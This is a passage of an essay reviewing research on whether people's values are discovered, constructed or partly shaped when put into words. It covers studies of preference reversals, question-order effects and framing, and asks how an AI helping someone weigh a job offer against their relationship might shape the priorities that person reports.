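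A second experiment tested whether the students were only justifying a choice they had already made. It left out the location and told students to hold off deciding because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. Students who ended up choosing Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings before anyone asked which job they were leaning toward. Those who chose Splendor showed no reliable shift until after the final decision, so the evidence for early shifts comes from only one group.

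A follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), found that most of the changes did not last. Ratings of the features' desirability had returned to about their original level a week later, and in a second experiment they did so within fifteen minutes for three of four groups. Simon and colleagues also note that students' choices generally agreed with their initial ratings, and they describe the shifts as amplifying existing preferences rather than reversing them.

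Importance ratings, which are closer to value priorities, recovered less clearly. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance students gave to the aspects on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and was still only 4.75 a week later. But by then the importance of the aspects on which the chosen job was better had also dropped below its starting level, so the students may have lost interest in these jobs. There were also only 28 students.

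### How a made preference settles

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) did not believe that people build every preference from nothing, which would make experienced buyers as easy to sway as beginners. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, they studied what kind of experience makes a preference settle. They had 84 students get to know a set of unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. One group made hard choices, in which a sound that was better in one way was worse in another. Another made easy choices between two sounds that differed only in points. Two other groups made no choices at this stage.

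All the students then made 45 hard choices and rated the sounds. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of their choices contradicted these ratings. However, three of the groups became more consistent over the 45 choices, while the hard-choice group showed no significant trend, which Hoeffler and Ariely take to mean that its preferences had largely settled already. The students who had begun with easy choices were more confident in their preferences than those who had begun with hard ones, apparently because they wrongly took the ease of the questions as a sign that they knew what they liked.

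Practice has limits, too. In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, students chose repeatedly among microwave ovens and then rated them all. The final ratings contradicted 60% of the choices in the first half and 49% in the second. They conclude that economists and construction theorists are both right "some of the time", because people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and rely on more stable ones later.

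### From gambles to loyalties

Almost all of this evidence concerns gambles, prices, consumer goods and imaginary jobs. A defender of discovery can say that it shows only how people behave when they have little at stake and no lasting commitment to guide them, as with a 2/12 chance of 79 chips. Loyalty to a partner is different, because people act on it for years, make sacrifices for it, and recognise it as their own without consulting a list of features. No experiment described here made anyone care about something they had previously been indifferent to.

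The effects also appear in serious matters. In the road safety problem, people had to weigh lives against money. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. Of these people, 41% chose the clean air but put a higher cash value on the computer. They probably did care about the environment, but they had no steady answer to how much it mattered compared with something else.

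Values may even be easier to sway than job features. Simon and colleagues had found larger coherence shifts in earlier work on legal cases, and they suggest this was partly because the arguments were more abstract and ambiguous. A higher salary is always better than a lower one, whichever job a person is leaning towards, but either of two legal precedents can reasonably seem stronger. Loyalty is ambiguous in the same way. Someone leaning towards staying can say it means not uprooting their partner, while someone leaning towards going can say it means earning enough to support them both.

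The long-term stability of people's broad values is harder to explain on the construction view. Shifts that fade in fifteen minutes cannot account for a person who ranks loyalty near the top year after year. The idea of precedents explains this better. Perhaps this person once turned down a posting abroad for accidental reasons, came to think of themselves as someone who puts their partner first, and made later decisions to match. Their loyalty would then have been constructed before the conversation with the AI, and good questions could uncover it, as the discovery view holds. The construction view is therefore most convincing about how a person ranks two values in a decision unlike any they have faced.

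### The job offer under construction

Suppose the AI asks the person how large a raise would make the move worthwhile, and they say $15,000. Later it asks whether they would go or stay for exactly that raise, and they say they would stay, because their relationship comes first. We would expect this from the road safety problem, because having to answer in dollars gives the salary extra weight, while a plain choice favours whatever seems most important. An AI might conclude from the first answer alone that the person would give up a good deal for their career, or from the second alone that their partner matters above all.

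If the AI had first asked whether $5,000 would be enough, the person might have named a lower figure. Their later answers, about a longer commute or a year of living apart, could then have been consistent with that figure, which would make it look like something they had known all along.

Now suppose they mention that the new office is in a lively neighbourhood, and they begin to lean towards going. Over the next few messages, their partner's reluctance may start to seem less serious, and the chance to lead a team more important, though they have learned nothing new about either. If the AI then tells them that growth matters most to them, they will probably agree, because at that moment it does, but a week later it may not. Simon and colleagues suggest that this fading helps explain why people regret decisions. People choose when an option looks its best, and afterwards it goes back to seeming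 only slightly better than the alternative. The researchers expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, so someone who rereads the AI's summary every evening might prolong this one.

On this view, the AI should still ask questions. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) wanted researchers who survey the public about environmental policy to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An AI that took this advice would ask about hard trade-offs, such as whether the person would accept two years of weekend visits for a job they might never be offered again. It would avoid easy questions that leave people sure of themselves without settling anything. If a priority emerged, there would be no earlier one for it to match, but the person could still ask whether they had considered the right things and whether their reasons would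 persuade them if they were leaning the other way.

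## The view that putting a value into words partly shapes it

On the articulation view, people start from something real but indefinite. This can explain why their broad values stay fairly stable while their answers about particular trade-offs change with the question. The person with the job offer has to use what they already care about to work out how much two years of weekend visits should count against the chance to lead a team. Psychologists arrived at this view while trying to design better surveys, and the philosopher Charles Taylor reached it by asking what people do when they reflect on their own desires.

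### From basic values to a particular answer

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff arranged theories about people's values along a range. At one end is the view that people have a worked-out answer to almost any question about what they want, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end is the view that people have a few basic values and infer the more specific ones when asked. In between is the view that people have settled views on parts of an issue and must fill in the rest. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have worked-out values on familiar matters they had reason to think about and had heard others discuss, especially if there were few consequences and people had already experienced those consequences.

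Gregory (2002) explains in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* that choosing between two sandwiches is easy because people know both foods and a mistake means only a slightly worse lunch. Choices become harder when the options are unfamiliar or very different, or when a mistake would be serious. The job offer is a mixed case, because the person knows their partner well but has never lived apart from them.

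A value can also be definite in one respect and indefinite in another. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe an experiment in which people judged how many times worse or better for society a death from each of 34 causes was than the loss of a fixed sum of money. The sum was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had a dollar figure in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been about a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89. The two groups largely agreed on how the deaths compared with one another, but apparently had no idea what any of them was worth in money. Ariely and colleagues' students showed a similar pattern when they ranked products sensibly around arbitrary prices.

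In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) describe people as inferring specific preferences from their basic values. People look for cues when they do this, and the world that supplies the cues may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The psychologists think that people who understand these influences have a better chance of learning what they want. This assumes that there is something to learn, even though the specific preference is new.

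In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), the same three had earlier questioned what they called an "article of faith" among researchers, that people have reasonably well-defined opinions which careful questions can bring out. In *Measuring Labile Values*, they warned that a questioner can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. They proposed more interaction, with a questioner who admits to helping people create their values as well as state them. They did not promise that this would work, since even great care might leave people with contradictory values.

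An AI would therefore need to estimate where the person falls on Fischhoff's range. If they have a worked-out priority, it should ask a clear question and add nothing. If they have only basic values to work from, adding nothing also has a drawback, because they will probably base their answer on whichever consideration came to mind first.

### What architects have to get right

Gregory and colleagues, who compared researchers to architects, were writing about surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect something such as a lake. They argued that people can value a lake strongly without having a sum of money in mind. Residents of Toronto, for example, were willing to pay almost as much to maintain fishing in one small area of Ontario as in all of the province's lakes. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, concluded that such answers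 are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences. The person with the job offer who says they would need another $15,000 may also be expressing how strongly they feel about moving.

Gregory and colleagues proposed judging a survey by its procedure, since there is no true figure to compare its answer with. They set out five requirements, each guarding against a particular fault.

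| Requirement | Fault it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Cover all the aspects of the issue that people value | People simplify a complex question and neglect important aspects |
| Keep people willing to answer | People refuse or answer "zero" about something they care about |
| Exclude irrelevant considerations | Anger at a polluter inflates the value of what was damaged |
| Separate facts from values | People have to understand the science before they can say what they care about |
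| Ask the right question | "What would you pay?" brings in people's own budgets when the polluter will pay |

Most of this applies to the job offer. The person should not have to guess the rents in the new city to say how much security matters to them. Their anger at a manager who once passed them over may have no bearing on where they want to live. A question about the size of the raise is the wrong one if they are really deciding whether to live apart from their partner.

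Gregory and colleagues recommend that an analyst first ask the people affected what matters to them, then have them score the possible outcomes on each aspect from 0 to 100 and weigh the aspects against one another. The analyst also checks the weights for consistency. Suppose someone says that going from the worst to the best outcome matters twice as much for their relationship as for their work, and four times as much for their work as for their salary. They should then agree that it matters eight times as much for their relationship as for their salary. If they don't, they have to revise at least one of the three judgements. The analyst then varies the weights to see whether the result changes. If the same option comes out best under every set of weights the person finds plausible, they can decide without settling on exact ones.

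Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison with architecture by proposing a "building code", a set of guidelines for reducing faults in how people construct preferences. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote their warning that people may try to solve the wrong problem, with options or objectives that they would not find most critical on reflection. An advisor can guard against this by helping people list their objectives and options before weighing them. Bond and colleagues add that someone who overlooks an objective may also ignore information about how the options differ on it.

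Another problem for such a code is the prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to reduce this effect in the judgments of two managers of oyster habitats. Their final weights appeared to be free of it, but two people are too few to show that the method works in general.

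Payne and colleagues also wanted the code to depend on the purpose of the questions. An AI predicting whether the person will take the job should account for their anger at the manager, because it may well affect what they do. If the AI is helping them decide, it should ask whether they want their anger to affect the decision.

Good procedure still leaves room for misunderstanding. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick point out in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* that people often add details to a simple question to make it real enough to answer, and neglect details of a complicated one. If the AI asks whether the person would accept two years apart, meaning two years with a visit every weekend, they may picture two years of phone calls and sincerely answer a different question.

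### Taylor on getting oneself right

The psychologists explain how people can build an answer carefully, but not what would make one careful answer truer to the person than another. Taylor tried to explain this in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?" (Meijer, *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, 2018).

Taylor begins by distinguishing two ways of evaluating desires. Someone who puts off lunch to swim first is only arranging to satisfy both desires. But someone who refuses to run away because it would be cowardly is judging the desire to run unworthy, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. The person with the job offer might stay because evenings at home are pleasant, or because leaving would seem like a betrayal. Their choice of words matters more in the second case, because words like "betrayal" get their meaning from contrasts. Nobody can understand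 courage without understanding cowardice, and once the person describes staying as loyal, going starts to look disloyal.

Taylor denies that people simply choose these evaluations. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance. Sartre thought that no reason could settle the matter, so the young man had to choose without grounds. Taylor replies that the young man faces a dilemma only because he did not create either claim on him. If he had created them, he could escape by declaring one void. The person with the job offer can't cancel their partner's claim this way either.

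This is a good argument against the idea that people deliberately choose their values, but a weaker one against the psychologists' construction view. In Simon and colleagues' job-choice experiments, students' ratings shifted without anyone deciding to shift them. A priority formed this way could seem as unchosen as one held for twenty years.

Taylor holds that people have a sense of what is worthy or important which they have not fully put into words. When they try to express it, they give shape to something that was confused or only half formed, and this changes it in a way that calling a table brown does not change the table.

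Taylor gives the example of a man struggling to stop overeating. At first the man sees this as a matter of dignity and degradation. Then someone persuades him that it is only about health and getting more satisfaction overall. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but no longer for the sake of self-respect, and his shame disappears or turns into something else. Taylor says the desire itself has changed. He also insists that some interpretations are more truthful than others, and that people can deceive themselves. In his words, "an articulation can be wrong, and yet it shapes what it is wrong about".

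Something similar could happen if the AI summarizes "I don't want to do this without her" as a worry about being unfair, and the person with the job offer accepts that summary. They may begin to feel guilty rather than attached to her. Their partner could relieve the guilt by telling them to go, but they would still be going without her.

### Values a person is trying to acquire

Taylor's examples concern things people already care about in some way. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who are trying to care about something new, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet be moved by the music's full value, or she wouldn't need the class. She may have to bribe herself to stay awake during a symphony. Yet she wants more than a good grade, because she suspects the music has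 a value she can't yet hear. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", meaning that people act on them in anticipation of a value they expect to understand better later.

The person with the job offer might likewise want to lead a team because they hope to become someone who cares about helping others do well. If the AI asked what they value now, they would rank mentoring low, and a summary based on that ranking would miss why they want to lead a team. The AI might do better to ask what they hope to come to care about, and what has given them a glimpse of it.

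On Callard's account, people can judge their early attempts to describe a value by the fuller understanding they reach later. But this standard is hard to apply when each option would change the person. Someone who leaves home for a job managing people may think, five years later, that their doubts about going were timid. If they stay home for those five years instead, they may think the ambition was shallow. Either way, they would approve of the path they took, so later approval alone cannot show which account of their values was better when they chose.

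### What people put into stories

If people's values are partly unformed, the format of a question should affect which values they manage to express. The anthropologist Terre Satterfield thought that surveys about nature recorded little about spiritual and moral values because they gave people few opportunities to express them. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) reports a study of 175 people from a university community, who each did one of three written tasks. Sixty read a one-page story about logging in the Pacific Northwest and explained their emotional response to it. Forty-eight had to resolve a conflict over a rare pine whose bark could treat cancer. The others looked at a photograph of a person in an old forest or on logged land, and wrote a story about what that person was thinking and feeling.

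Satterfield and a graduate student sorted the responses into 25 kinds of value and counted 416 expressions of them. Only about 5% concerned economic value or employment, although some of the stories mentioned timber jobs. People wrote much more about keeping ecosystems healthy, the rights of nature, and feelings of awe.

Satterfield did not ask a comparison group what they would pay for a forest, so these results alone do not show that cost questions miss such values. Gregory and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study of air quality, in which 35% of people either refused to name a price for an improvement or said they would pay nothing, though they reported on other scales that they valued it strongly.

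The values people expressed also differed between Satterfield's tasks. Of the 32 people who wrote about the old forest, 25 expressed a spiritual or philosophical value and one mentioned rights. Of the 48 who had to resolve the conflict over the pine, none expressed a spiritual value and 34 mentioned rights. The tasks differed in subject as well as format, and a photograph of huge mossy trees is more likely to inspire awe than a shortage of medicine. Still, it is probable that many people in both groups cared about both kinds of value and that each task brought out part of what they cared about.

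The researchers also contributed some of the words. One participant wrote about a woman who becomes aware of "how small her role actually is" in the continuation of life. Satterfield classified this as a spiritual value, using categories from a book by the philosopher Holmes Rolston. The participant might have agreed with "spiritual" or found it too grand. An AI makes the same kind of judgement when it summarises someone's remarks as "growth" or "loyalty".

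For the job offer, the AI could ask the person to describe an ordinary Tuesday evening two years after the move, then do the same for two years after turning the offer down. In telling these stories, they might reveal that they dread eating alone or are bored at work, which they would not mention when naming a salary. But Satterfield found that stories did not show how people would trade one value for another, and recommended combining them with more structured methods, so the AI should not treat the stories as the truth and the salary as a distortion.

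### Whether an account of someone's values can fail

One objection to the articulation view is that it may allow any result. If putting a value into words changes it, an AI could defend a bad summary by claiming that the person's values had changed to fit. Taylor answers that an articulation must be faithful to the person's earlier sense of what matters. But he also says that people questioning their most basic evaluations have no fixed yardstick, only that same unformed sense. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves the notion of articulation "woefully under-articulated".

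However, people sometimes reject their own formulations, which suggests that their earlier sense of what they value can rule some out. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) studied values that people say they would never trade for anything else, such as keeping old forests from being cut down for profit. Asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on these claims. The person might say that nothing could make them live apart from their partner, then remember that they would do so for six months to care for a dying parent. They can recognise that their first statement was too strong by comparing it with something else they care about.

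An account can also fail by misidentifying a motive. Watson points out in *Free Agency* that people may be reluctant to move away from their family only because of their upbringing, without judging that they ought to stay. An AI that calls such reluctance loyalty is wrong. The person may be able to detect the mistake by asking themselves, when calm, whether they would think less of someone who left.

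Another problem is that two methods of eliciting values can give different answers. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on energy policy in West Germany, where participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with values that researchers had elicited formally. The participants were eager to resolve these conflicts and did so. The conflicts show that a formal procedure can produce an account that people don't immediately accept. The resolutions are harder to interpret, because people can remove a conflict by correcting the account or by changing their minds to fit it.

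A description of someone's values may even feel wrong to them at first because it is accurate. Drawing on the psychoanalyst Bruce Fink, Carrigan (2024), in *Articulating what is latent is easier then articulating what is repressed*, distinguishes between thoughts that people recognise as something they had always dimly known and repressed thoughts, which may shock them. Carrigan thinks Taylor's account fits the first kind better. If so, people will find it easiest to articulate the values that are least uncomfortable to admit.

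The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson challenges this view in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), which supports the discovery side. He argues that people have "inherent preferences", lasting dispositions to like certain things, which may lie dormant until they try them. Calling a pillow "medium" may affect whether someone buys it, but after a month, whether they like it will depend more on how their neck feels than on the label. The person with the job offer may have a similar disposition to be miserable living alone. If the AI called the separation an investment in the couple's future, that might change what the loneliness means to them, but they would probably still be lonely. Words seem to have less influence on how an experience will feel than on what people think it means about them.

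A strict constructionist who shares Slovic's doubt about whether preferences exist before people are asked about them would object that the articulation view assumes too much. If someone's prior sense of what matters is compatible with several rankings, the conversation must have selected the one they ended up with. This objection is strong when applied to rankings but much weaker when applied to the values themselves. Walasek and Brown (2023) suggest in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that people have no universal scale for comparing everything they value. If so, the lack of a settled ranking does not show that someone had no values to articulate.

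So the articulation view sets a standard that a dialogue could fail, but several different accounts may meet it. For the person with the job offer, "you don't really care about your partner" would fail, and so would "growth matters most to you" if it rested only on a few remarks about salary. But "your relationship comes first, unless the separation is short" and "you want both and refuse to rank them" might each fit everything the person had felt and done before. If the AI offers only the first of these and the person accepts it, the AI has helped settle a question that the person's values had left open.

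## How question order and framing change the values people report

An AI that helps someone weigh a job against a relationship has to ask about one of them first. If the person's sense of what matters is partly unformed, as the articulation view holds, whatever comes to mind first may help form it. Psychologists and pollsters were studying this effect long before people could discuss decisions with AI. One explanation, query theory, is based on how memory works.

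### The questions people put to their own memory

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that people build preferences from what they remember, rather than storing a finished set or starting from nothing. Someone choosing between three CDs tries to remember how they felt about these or similar ones. They search their memory by asking themselves a series of questions, usually without noticing, and their preference depends on the order of those questions. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) named this "query theory" in *Aspects of Endowment*.

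The process has four steps. People first break the decision into separate questions, such as what they like about a CD and what they dislike. The task then determines which question they answer first. Someone who has to pick a CD starts with what they like, and someone who has to reject one starts with what they dislike. A homeowner setting a price thinks first of the house's good features, while a buyer may think first of its drawbacks. Next, the answers to the first question make answers to the second harder to recall. Psychologists call this interference, and Weber and Johnson compare it to trying to remember a new phone number right after someone has read out the old one. Finally, people judge by what they have recalled, which is mostly answers to the first question.

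Weber and Johnson cite experiments in which Hoch asked people to list reasons they would buy a product and reasons they wouldn't. The list people wrote first was longer. Those who began with reasons for buying were also more likely to predict that they would buy the product.

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan used the theory to explain why people who have just been given a mug typically demand at least twice as much money to give it up as other people would accept instead of a mug. Owners think first about why they would keep the mug, while the others think first about the money. Changing the order in which people considered the two could eliminate the gap, or produce a similar gap between people who did not own the mug. This is good evidence that the order itself matters, because the mug and the money stayed the same.

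Interference does not last long. It disappeared when Hoch left some time between the lists and the prediction, and the second list then had more influence than the first. So the order of questions can favour either side, depending on how soon people decide. But a question can also have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson report that people who had answered one question about whether they intended to buy a computer were about a third more likely to buy one over the following months. People in such studies typically don't remember the question.

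### Clinton and Gore

Pollsters can measure order effects by asking two random halves of a sample the same two questions in opposite orders. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes about Clinton when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton.

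The full pattern of answers, among people who said yes or no to both questions, shows who moved.

| Whom people called honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Only Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Only Clinton | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Neither | 28.86% | 21.30% |

Asking first about Gore, the more trusted of the two, made people more favourable to both men. About 7 points more people trusted both, and about 7 points fewer trusted neither. The share who trusted exactly one of them hardly changed, at 22.14% (17.67 + 4.47) with Clinton first and 22.46% (19.91 + 2.55) with Gore first.

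Wang and Busemeyer had predicted that these two sums would be equal, a rule they call the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). If *A* and *B* are two yes-or-no questions, and the letters stand in the order in which people answer them, the rule is:

p(*A* yes, *B* no) + p(*A* no, *B* yes) = p(*B* yes, *A* no) + p(*B* no, *A* yes)

According to this rule, question order can change how many people say yes to each question, but not how many say yes to one and no to the other.

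The prediction comes from the mathematics of quantum physics, in which measuring one property of a particle can change the result of measuring another. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's opinion as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a line. The lines for "yes" and "no" to the same question are at right angles. The probability of an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's line, so an arrow close to the "yes" line makes a yes likely. Once the person answers, the arrow moves to the line they chose, and its new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

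In their illustration, the arrow's starting position gives a 70% chance of a yes about Clinton and a 96% chance of a yes about Gore. The "yes" lines for the two men are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer about Gore, the arrow is 45 degrees from both answers about Clinton, and the chance of a yes about Clinton is 50%. The chance of a yes about Gore is likewise 50% when Clinton comes first. The initial gap of 26 points therefore disappears when each man is asked about second. Other angles would change the effect, but the QQ equality would still hold, because in this mathematics moving from one line to another is exactly as likely as moving back.

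*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the equality on national surveys of between 651 and 3,006 people each. There were 70 surveys, according to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), and the equality held whenever one question came straight after the other. It failed, as the model predicts, when people received new information between the questions. In a poll about whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, interviewers described each player's offence before asking about him, and the two sums differed by 15 points.

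### Settled opinions can produce the same pattern

Wang told Inside Science that order effects arise because people put together their opinions on complex issues to suit the immediate situation. On the construction view, people form their values in much the same way. According to *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, in the simple version of the model someone who is certain about Clinton must be uncertain about Gore.

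But the equality does not require any of this. *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* proposes "repeat-choice" models, which explain it with ordinary probability. Suppose, for example, that everyone has a settled opinion of both men: 47% trust both, 28% trust only Gore, 5% trust only Clinton and 20% trust neither. Suppose also that a third of the people who trust only one man repeat their first answer to the second question. Those in this third who trust only Gore would say "no" twice if asked about Clinton first and "yes" twice if asked about Gore first. The other two thirds of people with mixed opinions would still give two different answers in either order, so the equality would hold. These assumptions reproduce every figure in the Gallup table to within 1.3 percentage points.

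The example shows that a large order effect, even one that follows a precise law, doesn't prove that people had no opinion before the pollster called. It doesn't show that they had settled opinions, either. Repetition could not explain a 1995 poll in which asking first about Bob Dole, the more trusted of two Republican leaders, lowered trust in the other, Newt Gingrich, from 48% to 41%. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect, and they call the narrowing of the gap between Clinton and Gore an assimilation effect.

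Question order also does not always change people's answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 people in a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, one about Germany and one about Europe, and found that the order made no difference to their answers. Wang and Busemeyer did find an effect on a question closer to values. Support for affirmative action for racial minorities was 53% when that question came first and 59% when it followed the same question about women. Support for programmes for women was 70% when that question came first and 64% when it came second.

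### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of two moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, though one might expect people who have thought hard about moral questions to be harder to sway. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Most people think that pushing is wrong, but many accept flipping the switch. People who read Push first are more likely to condemn both actions than people who read Switch first.

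Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger experiment under conditions meant to help philosophers do better, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to rate such cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. They rated pushing 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Of those who read the switch case first, 24% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read the push case first.

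Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they had already held a stable opinion about it. When the researchers included a variant in which the victim falls through a trapdoor, 26% of the ethics specialists gave their two cases the same rating if Switch came first, compared with 56% if it came second.

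The same experiment tested framing. Participants read, for example, about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other was a gamble with a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the description was about people saved, and 79% when it was about deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

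People might have good reasons to respond to the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss Mandel's suggestion that "200 people will be saved" may sound like "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than one that saves exactly 200. They doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same influence on a second, similar problem with the opposite wording, but participants' choices on that problem were closer to an even split.

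### From verdicts to principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked philosophers about a general principle, the doctrine of the double effect, because a verdict on a boxcar case is not itself a value. The doctrine holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of achieving it, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, but only 46% did after reading Push first. With two pairs of cases, endorsement was 70% when the order of both pairs favored the doctrine and 28% when the order of both favored rejecting it. Schwitzgebel concludes that order influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and that they then picked a principle to fit their judgments.

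This finding is much less secure than the effect on the verdicts. In the 2015 experiment, philosophers endorsed the doctrine at about the same rate whether Switch came first (59%) or second (62%). The later questionnaire differed from the earlier one, and the researchers think its other scenarios may have affected the result, but for now it would be unwise to conclude that question order reliably changes philosophers' principles.

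People also disagree about whether such a change would be a mistake. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, pointed out that on some views of ethics people should start from particular judgements and look for principles that fit them. Schwitzgebel replied that people can reach a true principle this way, but that these philosophers' principles depended on something they would not accept as a reason. The same distinction applies to value clarification. Someone can reasonably decide that loyalty matters most to them after thinking about their partner, but they would probably be unhappy to learn that they would have said "achievement" if the questions had come in the other order.

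### Giving reasons for a value

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that people treat values such as honesty and equality as truisms, beliefs that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. If so, people may hold a value strongly without having many reasons for it, and looking for reasons could change the value regardless of question order.

Maio and Olson found that asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values changed how they rated those values. In a second experiment, the ratings changed only when the researchers had not given people reasons supporting the values. Merely thinking about a value is therefore unlikely to change it. People seem to have changed their ratings because they looked for support and found little.

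A third experiment bears on whether the new ratings were more accurate. For people who closely monitor how they come across and adjust their behaviour accordingly, ratings made after analysing reasons predicted related attitudes less well than their earlier ratings had. Other people's ratings showed no such decline. Asking why is one of the most natural ways to help someone clarify a value, but an AI that asks "why does loyalty matter to you?" may then get a less accurate rating of loyalty from some people than if it hadn't asked.

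Having reasons for a value can also protect it. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had first worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a later message attacking it. Asking someone for reasons might therefore unsettle a value at first but make it steadier once they have found an answer.

Other researchers have tried to change values on purpose. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles. Most involved university students, and most measured values before and after a task. The review concluded that people can be led to voluntarily change how important they rate their values or how they rank them. A change in ranking is more relevant to the person with the job offer.

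Some of these changes last for weeks. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) gave students exercises that emphasised the importance of helping people. Compared with a control group, the students came to rate benevolence as more important, and in one experiment the increase lasted at least four weeks. But the exercises were designed to persuade, so we can infer little from them about how long the effects of a neutral question would last. Many of the shifts in Simon and colleagues' job-choice studies, where nobody tried to persuade the participants, faded much sooner.

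### What stays the same

Question order affects some answers much more than others, even within one experiment. In the boxcar study, it shifted ratings of Switch by one point but ratings of Push by only 0.3. People seem to have a firm reaction to pushing someone to their death, and to bring their less certain view of the switch into line with it if they can. In the Gallup poll, the two columns of the table would match if fewer than one person in ten had answered differently. The order may have changed more people's answers than that, in directions that cancelled out, but the poll doesn't suggest that most opinions depended on it.

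The results suggest that a value is more stable if the person has already worked out reasons for it, and that a judgement is more stable if the person reacts strongly to the case. Wide agreement that a value is important does not seem to make it more stable, since Maio and Olson's theory is about such values. None of the experiments here ranks values by how easily they change.

Defenders of the discovery view can explain order effects as a failure of recall. According to query theory, people draw on memories they already have, and the first question makes some of these harder to recall. A person who lists three reasons to stay with their partner may have thirty more. This explanation fits Hoch's experiments, in which the interference went away with time. If partial recall were the whole problem, an AI could largely solve it by giving people more time to remember.

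The philosophers' answers are harder to explain in this way. Everything they needed to know about a case was on the screen, many had known the problem for years, and extra time did not help. The order changed how they weighed one death against five, which is closer to a priority than to a fact they could recall. Some order effects therefore support the view that people construct their priorities, but not that they construct the values behind them.

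### Career first or partner first

Suppose the AI first asks what the new job would do for the person's career. They mention leading a team, learning a new field, and getting away from a manager who passed them over. The AI then asks about their partner. They say that she doesn't want to move and would have to find new work, but they can't think of much else to say. If the AI immediately asks whether their career or their partner matters more, they may well say their career.

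Now suppose it begins with the partner. The person talks about their evenings together, the friends they share, and the winter when she looked after them through an illness. When the AI turns to the job, the person says it pays better and would be a step up. Both lists are true in both conversations, but someone who has just thought about that winter is more likely to say their relationship comes first. If they put off the decision until the next day, the subject discussed second could have more influence instead, as it did in Hoch's experiments.

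The AI could also produce something like the boxcar effect. It might first ask whether the person would go if their partner begged them to stay, and the person might say no. If it then asks whether they would go if their partner were merely reluctant, they may say no again because the two cases now look alike. If the AI had asked about reluctance first, they might have said yes to that and still said no to the begging. An AI with only the first pair of answers could conclude that this person would never put their career ahead of their partner's wishes.

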